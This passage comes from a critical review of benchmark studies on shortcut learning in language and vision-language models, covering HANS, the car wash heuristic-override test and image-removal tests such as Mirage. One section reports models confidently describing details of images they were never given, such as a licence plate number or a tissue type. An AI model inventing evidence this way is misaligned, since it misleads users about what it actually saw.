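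The difference between a model's MNLI and HANS scores therefore no longer measures the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Comparing HANS cases where the heuristic agrees with the correct label to those where it conflicts is still useful, because the two groups share a vocabulary and have similar constructions. A large difference in accuracy between them needs an explanation whatever the training text contained.

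### Shortcut Suite

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on a collection called Shortcut Suite. It includes 3,000 MNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels, and 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS. The zero-shot prompt only describes the task, and the few-shot prompt adds three solved MNLI pairs. Each prompt also has a chain-of-thought version, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. In the table, "reasoning" means the zero-shot prompt with chain of thought. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on agreeing cases, then on conflicting cases.

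| Model and prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.6% | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4, reasoning | 81.3% | 94.0% / 100% | 98.0% / 61.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 49.4% | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 54.3% | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
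| LLaMA2-13B, reasoning | 56.3% | 59.7% / 74.6% | 52.5% / 56.8% | 53.9% / 41.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B, zero-shot | 57.7% | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B, few-shot | 57.8% | 100% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, few-shot | 35.6% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

GPT-4's zero-shot score on MNLI is close to BERT's in McCoy and colleagues' original test. But for each of the three heuristics HANS tests, BERT got at most 16% of the cases where the heuristic gives the wrong answer right.

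ChatGLM3's HANS scores are consistent with either using the lexical overlap heuristic or always answering "entailment". Its MNLI score of 35.6% is barely above the 33.3% that a constant answer would get, so its HANS scores don't show whether it relies on word overlap.

LLaMA2-70B has almost the same few-shot HANS scores, but it can't have been giving a constant answer on MNLI, where it scored 57.8%. Even if it got every entailed MNLI pair right, it must also have got at least 37% of the others right, while it never reached 4% on the conflicting cases in HANS. It answered "entailment" far more often on the HANS pairs, and the obvious candidate for the cause is the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

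Some small models still give the same answer to nearly every input. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 did this on a controlled inference task with 42,000 prompts, while Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, which are of similar size, did the task reliably.

The solved examples in a prompt act a little like a training set. When GPT-3.5 was given three MNLI pairs in its prompt, its accuracy on conflicting lexical overlap cases fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while its accuracy on agreeing ones rose from 69.5% to 93.3%. Yuan and colleagues also tried examples from the shortcut datasets themselves, which raised average accuracy. Across agreeing and conflicting cases in all three parts of HANS, it was 63% with no examples, 59% with MNLI examples and 72% with examples from the shortcut datasets. They concluded that the results were still worse than with no examples,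 which is true of the conflicting subsequence and constituent cases but not of this average.

Their conclusion that chain of thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts needs the same correction. They point out that it raised LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on conflicting constituent cases by 40.9 points. But accuracy on the agreeing ones fell by 42 points, which left the average slightly lower than before. The prompt removed the model's bias towards answering "entailment" without making it better at distinguishing the two kinds of case. GPT-4 gained 14 points on conflicting constituent cases but lost 12 on subsequences, and its average over all of HANS stayed between 90% and 91%. Across the eight models, the change in that average ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 7.

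The heuristic sometimes appears in the models' written reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them, Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea".

Shortcut Suite also tests models more directly, by adding a cue to MNLI pairs without changing the right answer. Appending phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses lowered GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3% and made it predict "contradiction" more often. Part of the drop may come from the oddness of the sentences, since repeating phrases like "red is red" five times, with no negation, lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

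### HANS scores since GPT-4

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o on MNLI and HANS without giving it examples. The model scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. When the researchers added a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom, the HANS score rose to 87% but the MNLI score fell to 75%. They traced both changes to the graphs, which exaggerate small differences between sentences and so led the model to answer "non-entailment" more often. On HANS, those extra answers happened to be right more often than wrong.

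GPT-4o's 82% is lower than the 90% that GPT-4 averages in Shortcut Suite, but the prompts and samples differed, so we cannot safely conclude that the newer model is worse. For GPT-3.5, Min, Yang and Wein cite a HANS score of 75% from another group, while its average in Shortcut Suite is 63%. The set-up alone can therefore produce a difference of ten points between two studies.

HANS is still used in 2026, but mostly on small models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a HANS score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, which is close to guessing. Amplifying a few of the model's internal components that handle long-distance grammatical links raised the score to 54.9%. *UNMASK* used fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. These results don't show how a leading model of 2026 would do on HANS, and developers are unlikely to publish that figure. According to *Lost in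 Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-3 paper was the only release paper for a large language model that reported any NLI score, and it used a different dataset.

Tests of logic give some idea of what to expect from newer models, because they also set a surface cue, the believability of the conclusion, against the right answer. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on such arguments. Six judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and five scored below 70%. The best models had precision and recall above 97%, so they weren't favouring one answer, and their judgements matched believability only about as often as expected by chance.

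Reasoning seems to help a great deal on this task. On *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, a Japanese set of arguments in which logic and belief conflict, GPT-5-mini reached about 99.7% and Qwen3-32B about 99%, against about 80% for GPT-4o. But ignoring plausibility, which is right in formal logic, may be wrong in conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared models on inferences whose formal validity can differ from their acceptability in everyday life. Reasoning models had systematic trouble when the two differed, and ordinary models prompted to reason often did better than reasoning models built on the same base.

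### Comparing entities when the model has the figures

A model may answer a HANS question wrongly because it lacks the grammar it needs. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose a task that let them check a model's knowledge separately. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?". In other prompts they asked for the figures themselves, such as each river's length. Their ten datasets cover attributes such as building height, city population and pepper hotness.

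The models' own figures implied the right answer more often than the models gave it. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B produced better figures than some much larger models but chose the right answer less often, so missing knowledge can't explain their worse choices.

Lehmann and colleagues looked at three cues: the order of the two names in the question, which one is more popular (measured by page views), and which one is closer in meaning to words like "longest". They selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own figures were right. For each cue they then calculated a risk ratio,

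risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one.

In the accuracy formula, this ratio is a/c. For example, a model with a ratio of 2 and an overall accuracy of 60% gets 80% of the agreeing cases and 40% of the conflicting cases right.

Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Having the right figures gave a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest models. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula using only the surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did.

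The order in which two rivers are named has no bearing on which is longer, so relying on it is clearly a mistake. Relying on popularity can be reasonable, because famous mountains do tend to be high. A model with imprecise figures for two heights may do well to pick the more famous mountain, just as an answer prior helps when an image is unclear. The larger models' behaviour partly fits this. They tended to follow their figures when the two figures were far apart and to follow the cues when the figures were unreliable, while the smallest models hardly made this distinction. Lehmann and colleagues say their analysis is only descriptive, so it doesn't establish that the quality of the figures causes the switch.

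Letting the Qwen3 models reason first raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and agreement with their own figures by about as much. Agreement was still well below 100%, the rate a model would reach if it wrote down both numbers and compared them. In the reasoning the researchers read, the model often seemed to settle on an answer before producing any figures, then gave figures that supported it. Sometimes the model reached the 1,024-token limit before answering. Models that reason at much greater length might do better, but the study did not test any, and its largest model had no more than 32 billion parameters.

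### CenterBench: nested clauses with implausible content

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) again tested whether models follow the grammar of who did what to whom. Their test, CenterBench, has 360 sentences with clauses nested inside one another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and the hardest sentences have six. Half of the sentences are plausible. In the other half, each noun is paired with a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A reader who follows the grammar can answer questions about both kinds, but one who guesses from what mailmen usually do will misread the implausible sentences.

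The test has 9,720 questions. Easy ones ask who did something or what someone did. Medium ones ask how many entities there are, or what "the entity that was startled" did. Hard ones ask about chains of causes and consequences. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a reasoning version of each. The versions without reasoning fell from about 80% accuracy with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six.

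The headline result is a median difference between plausible and implausible sentences of 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude. These medians give an exaggerated idea of the overall effect. The detailed scores for Claude imply an average difference of only about 8 points, nearly all of it on the easy questions:

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six nested clauses, without reasoning | Six nested clauses, with reasoning | Average difference over all depths, without → with reasoning |
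|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80.9% / 43.0% | 94.6% / 91.9% | 22.1 → 4.1 points |
| Medium questions | 55.7% / 57.4% | 84.1% / 71.0% | 0.4 → 13.4 points |
| Hard questions | 18.0% / 15.6% | 58.8% / 60.8% | 0.6 → 1.4 points |

(Each pair of percentages gives accuracy on plausible and then on implausible sentences.)

With reasoning, Claude's accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences almost closed on the easy questions, where it had been largest. A gap opened on the medium questions, because accuracy rose much more for plausible sentences. The average gap over all three kinds of question therefore fell only from 8 points to about 6, even though Claude became far more accurate. Reasoning also helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences. In some of the written reasoning, a model counts the entities correctly and then rejects that count. In one case, Gemini chose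 the verb that made more sense over the one the grammar required.

On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did better on *implausible* sentences, scoring 20.4% compared with 14.8% on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations misled the models. With scores this low, the models may also have misunderstood the question. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer is that the dog's involvement had no consequence, but a sensible person might well answer that it barked.

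The two sets of sentences also differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, while a program produced the others by swapping in different verbs, including rare ones such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at". Unusual words could therefore explain part of the difference in results. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is fair, but it means the test can't separate a preference for sensible events from trouble with strange wording.

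The study's comparison with people is too small to settle much. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence, with three people assigned to each combination of plausibility and depth (up to four nested clauses). As depth increased, accuracy on the plausible sentences went from 83% to 67%, 39% and then 72%, which may reflect the particular sentences more than their depth. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

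### The car wash and the hidden constraint

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answered that you should walk, even though the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the Heuristic Override Benchmark around such questions. Each has an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, and an unstated constraint that overrules it. The benchmark has 500 prompts, and 14 models averaged 84.2% on the main questions, in which the constraint applies. They averaged 61.5% when the constraint was that an object had to be present at the destination. Accuracy also rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% to 84.3% on matched questions.

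A model can answer "drive" without any thought for the car, if it simply favours the cautious option. Questions on which caution is always right can't expose this, any more than VQA-CP's test set can expose a model that avoids the usual answers. So Li and colleagues made a second test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of prompts that differ by a small edit. One scenario changes "couch" to "lamp", which removes the need for a vehicle. Human raters had to agree that the edit reverses the better choice. The score is

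selectivity = P(cautious option | constraint present) − P(cautious option | constraint absent).

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always chooses correctly and 0 for one that ignores the constraint, whichever option it prefers. In HANS terms, prompts with the constraint are conflicting cases and those without it are agreeing cases. Selectivity equals a + c − 1, where a is accuracy on agreeing cases and c is accuracy on conflicting cases.

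| Model | Right with the constraint | Right without it | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 0.87 |

All ten models that Li and colleagues tested (the table shows six) did better on the conflicting cases. Across CORE-100 as a whole, then, the models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they wrongly followed the surface cue. They still tended to follow the cue when an object had to be present. They chose the cautious option in 73% of those cases, against 92% or more for every other kind of constraint, and GPT-5.4 did so in only 47%. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which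 pairs to keep.

An experiment on seven open models gives a better idea of how cue and constraint combine. Li and colleagues varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model treated the constraint as decisive, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead the two curves had nearly the same shape, with the car wash curve shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for instance, switched from walking to driving at about 5 kilometres for coffee and at about 2 for the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer for the car wash at every distance, but its curve sloped in the same way. It had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, so a shift of ordinary size was enough.

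Telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013 in the four models Li and colleagues tested. Only one of twelve planned comparisons, which covered three kinds of prompt, gave a reliable gain, of 0.04. But the models ran with their default reasoning settings, and DeepSeek R1 reasons before answering even without the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction adds little, but testing whether reasoning itself helps would require running the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

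Scoring can also make correct answers look like failures. When a judging model received a description of the constraint along with each answer, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-absent prompts as wrong. CORE-100 avoids this problem by using a program to read the chosen option. It is the most recent of these tests and used models as their providers served them in July 2026, though stronger models have appeared since.

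### Contamination and what the scores can support

Researchers usually can't check whether a model's training data included HANS. Madaan and colleagues were able to check because they work at Meta and trained two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. For each test item, they calculated the share of tokens that were part of an eight-token sequence also found in the training data. They found little or no overlap for HANS. Large parts of MNLI did overlap, perhaps because its premises come from public sources, but this made no difference to the scores.

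The result is reassuring about that collection of text, but less so about HANS in general, since many of its sentences are very short. "The judge called the lawyer" has five words, so the check would miss a web page that discussed it unless the neighbouring words matched too. Madaan and colleagues' result also doesn't cover other companies' data, or later stages of training, in which a developer might include HANS or something like it. New pairs from the old templates wouldn't solve the problem, because BERT got every part of HANS right after training on such pairs.

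Outsiders can change the test instead. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions after replacing the right option with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct answer. A model that has merely memorised the link between question and answer should fail. A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, however, because rejecting every other option may be harder than recognising a right one. The paired prompts in CORE-100 are better protected against memorisation, because a model that had memorised "drive" from the viral car wash question would do better on the prompts with the constraint and worse on those without it.

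High scores are harder to trust than low ones because a model may have been exposed to the test in training. GPT-4's 100% on lexical overlap cases where the heuristic gives the wrong answer could come from using grammar or from that exposure. LLaMA2-70B's 3.6% can't come from having learned the answers, and it is good evidence that the model, with that prompt, didn't use the grammar the task requires.

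Even a clear failure doesn't show where the heuristic came from. McCoy and colleagues could count the MNLI training pairs that supported or contradicted each heuristic. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4, so it is a conjecture that its errors come from a spurious correlation in its training data. The tests support only the narrower claim that a model's answers to certain questions depend on a cue that shouldn't decide them. Researchers could go further with a few models, such as OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. Lehmann and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2, but they estimated word associations from a separate set of word representations. Counting how often the more famous river is also the longer one in OLMo's training text would show whether the model's preference for famous names has a source there.

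## Tests that remove or contradict the image in current vision-language models

VQA-CP requires training a model on the benchmark's skewed training split, which outsiders can't do with today's large vision-language models (language models that also accept images). But they can leave out the image and measure how many questions a trained model still answers correctly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

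### Scores without the images

The researchers used six benchmarks, three general and three medical. They sent each question with its images or video frames and again without them, keeping the prompt the same, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The average for a single benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

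Random guessing accounts for part of this ratio. If a model gets 60% of four-option questions right with images and guesses at random without them, its accuracy falls to 25%, which is still 42% of the original. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD has only yes/no questions in the version used, so a model with 70% accuracy on it would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. A fairer ratio subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from both scores.

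Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to do this for three models and three benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (college-level questions in 30 subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). The last column assumes that guessing gets 25% right on MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% on the other two, which have five.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
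|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
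| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected ratios are much lower, but the models still do far better than chance without the images, even on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points, which conflicts with the statement by Asadi and colleagues that every model scored more without images than the images added.

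Some of the image-free accuracy comes from the answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 37.7% of 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* without the images. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options, its accuracy fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5 had apparently been ruling out unlikely options rather than working out the diagnosis.

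### Answering as if an image were there

Asadi and colleagues tested how often models point out that an image is missing by sending them 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with no image. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without expressing any doubt, more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate number, "BYR 3342". When asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. The researchers call these answers mirages. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark prompts, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

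Vision-language models can do worse on benchmarks when told that the image is missing. In one experiment, GPT-5.1 answered the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA without images, using two prompts. The ordinary prompt implied that there was an image. The other added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in five, and equal in two. If the subjects are independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

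Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image. This has some support, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's image-free accuracy. But they compared the two prompts on only one model, and the added sentence could have lowered accuracy for simpler reasons, such as making the model reason less or decline to choose. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Whatever caused the lower accuracy, this method will miss some questions that the same model can answer when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image.

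### Filtering a benchmark with the models under test

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images, using the ordinary prompt. The tester then deletes every question that at least one model got right and compares the models, with images, on the rest.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
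| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The filter removes about three quarters of each benchmark, but it would remove many questions even if the models answered at random. If three models independently pick at random among four options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions, or 49% with five options. Deleting 75% of the questions therefore doesn't mean that 75% have a usable clue in the text.

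*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes this comparison for a reading test. Three models answered without the passage, and the researchers dropped each question that at least two of them got right. This removed 49.7% of the questions, while guessing alone would be expected to remove 15.6%. Because the filter requires two correct answers, it is much less sensitive to luck than B-Clean.

The filtering method itself also causes part of the drop in scores. A model that gives the same answer with and without the image will score zero on the questions that B-Clean keeps, because it got all of them wrong without the image. The filter also selects questions that are hard for other reasons, including any with a wrong official answer. The "hard" examples that Gururangan and colleagues selected with a hypothesis-only classifier have the same problem.

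The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that the models use images. No model answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly without the image, but with it they got between 67% and 73% right, compared with the roughly 25% expected from guessing again. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on MicroVQA, however, is below the 20% that guessing would give. This suggests that it often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image, though wrong labels could have the same effect.

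After the filtering, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by about five questions, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by about ten. Asadi and colleagues take these two ranking changes as a sign that answers reached without the image had inflated the original scores, but the changes are too small to support this.

A filtered benchmark may not be clean for a new model, so Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a large failure of this kind in a text-only test of legal knowledge. The researchers filtered multiple-choice items until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% of them right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right from the options alone. A score without the question can also reflect a bias toward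 one answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2%, more than some much stronger models, because it answered A on 92% of the items and A was right on 29% of them.

### What a text-only model can learn from a benchmark

Testing a model without the image measures how well it can already answer from the text. To measure how much can be learned from the text alone, researchers can train a text-only model on the benchmark's questions, as they did with hypothesis-only baselines for NLI. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Without access to the X-rays, it beat all the leading vision-language models on held-out questions and scored more than 10% higher on average than radiologists.

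This result seriously undermines the benchmark because it shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. But the comparison with the radiologists and the other models is unfair. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, from which it could learn how often each finding is present and how correct options tend to be worded. The radiologists had no such training and, as far as the study reports, neither did the other models. The result also doesn't show how the radiologists or the larger models reached their answers.

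Many newer benchmarks have no training set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the test set into five parts. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four parts and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so the model is never tested on a question it was trained on. They call the procedure the Test-set Stress-Test.

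The same model's score before this training shows what it already knew, and the increase shows what it learned from the test set. In the table, the Qwen scores are the average probability the model gave the right option or, for numerical answers, a measure of how close its answer was to the right one, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Change | GPT-4o without images |
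|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

VSI-Bench contains questions about the sizes, positions and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, and a program generated most of them from templates. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2", a skew much like that in the old VQA data. Some CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can learn these patterns from a few hundred examples, but not from general knowledge.

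MMMU, the older version of MMMU-Pro, shows the reverse pattern. Qwen learned almost nothing from the other questions, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% right without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that image-free success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. That seems right, though this knowledge includes any test questions that GPT-4o had seen with their answers. The procedure can't distinguish knowing chemistry from remembering a question, because both raise a model's score before the extra training. By plain accuracy, Qwen gained 5.4 points on MMMU rather than losing 0.7, so the benchmark does have some learnable patterns, though few.

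The two kinds of clue would be hard to tell apart using only image-free scores. Before training, Qwen scored 24.2 on MMStar, a set of questions selected to require the image, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are close to chance. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

Such patterns can affect ordinary training too. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions generated from other rooms with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Nearly all of the improvement was available from the text, so the higher score with video gives little reason to believe that the model became much better at judging space.

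### Pruning the questions

The Test-set Stress-Test also gives each question a score, which is high if the text-only model could answer it. Brown and colleagues use these scores to remove questions in batches, retraining the text-only model after each batch because removing questions can create new patterns. As a control, they remove the same number of questions at random.

Their largest reduction came from rules written by hand, such as dropping a question if the object's size is close to the average for its kind. These rules removed 54% of VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned video model then scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without it, so the benefit of the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the benefit at 12.4, and automatic pruning at the same rate gave between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, removing the 100 highest-scoring questions changed the benefit of the images no more than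 random removal did, as expected if there was little to prune.

The random control shows that shrinking the benchmark does not by itself produce the same effect. It doesn't show that the pruned benchmark is a purer measure of the same ability, because the rules removed 86% of one type of question about directions and only 2% of an easier type. Of the seven models, only the two that had scored highest without the video benefited much more from it after pruning. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on the remaining questions, which may contain new patterns.

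### Whether a model uses the image it has

The missing-image results so far show that a question *can* be answered without the image, but not that a model ignores the image when it has one. A doctor might guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms and still change it after seeing the scan. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises in NLI, they similarly found that models used the premise even when the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the answer.

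Testing whether a model uses the image requires an image that conflicts with the answer the model would give without it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", five models were right on all the original pictures and on an average of 25% of the altered ones. A model could get a perfect score on the originals by always answering "yes", so that score is little evidence that the models used the images. But always answering "yes" would score zero on the altered pictures, so the models must have told the two versions apart in about a quarter of cases.

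*CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested models on counting parts in pairs of similar images, such as the ears of an ordinary rabbit and of a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In most of the errors, the models gave the usual number. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered images were not much harder to read, and the models' errors are hard to excuse as sensible use of a prior on unclear images. The models' internal states contained part of the evidence needed for the right answer, and the models attended less to the relevant parts of the image when they gave the usual number.

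Real photographs that contradict a model's expectations, such as one of a rabbit with four ears, are rare. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for them among GPT-4o's mistakes on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong. It then picked out 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious correlation, and people accepted 194 of them. In a typical case, someone holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

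The researchers then generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it for each question, keeping the right answer the same. They kept the question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and the ten generated images that contain the cue. With only ten images of each kind, some questions could pass by chance. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, its accuracy would drop by at least 30 points 13% of the time, and with three independent models, about a third of the questions would pass. In fact, 64% passed, so most of the cues probably do lower accuracy, but some may have passed by chance.

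All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below chance on the original photographs, with scores between 15.3% and 37.9% where guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. The researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so its 15.3% doesn't measure how often it makes such errors. But the other models' below-chance scores mean that they tended to choose the same wrong answers, as they would if the same cues misled them. On the generated images, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%.

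Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16% to 42% in a separate run. Training helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the generated images for some of the cues and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar original photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to ignore distracting features and use the whole scene, and that part of its earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts.

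Alternatively, the model could have learned to avoid tempting answers, an explanation familiar from VQA-CP, because the most tempting answer was wrong in every training example. This would explain why it improved on new questions of the same kind and got worse on ordinary ones. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gave a compromise of 64.8% and 74.5%, which fits both explanations. Testing the fine-tuned model on matched images without the cue would help distinguish them, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should do well on those too.

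### Harder questions and stronger expectations

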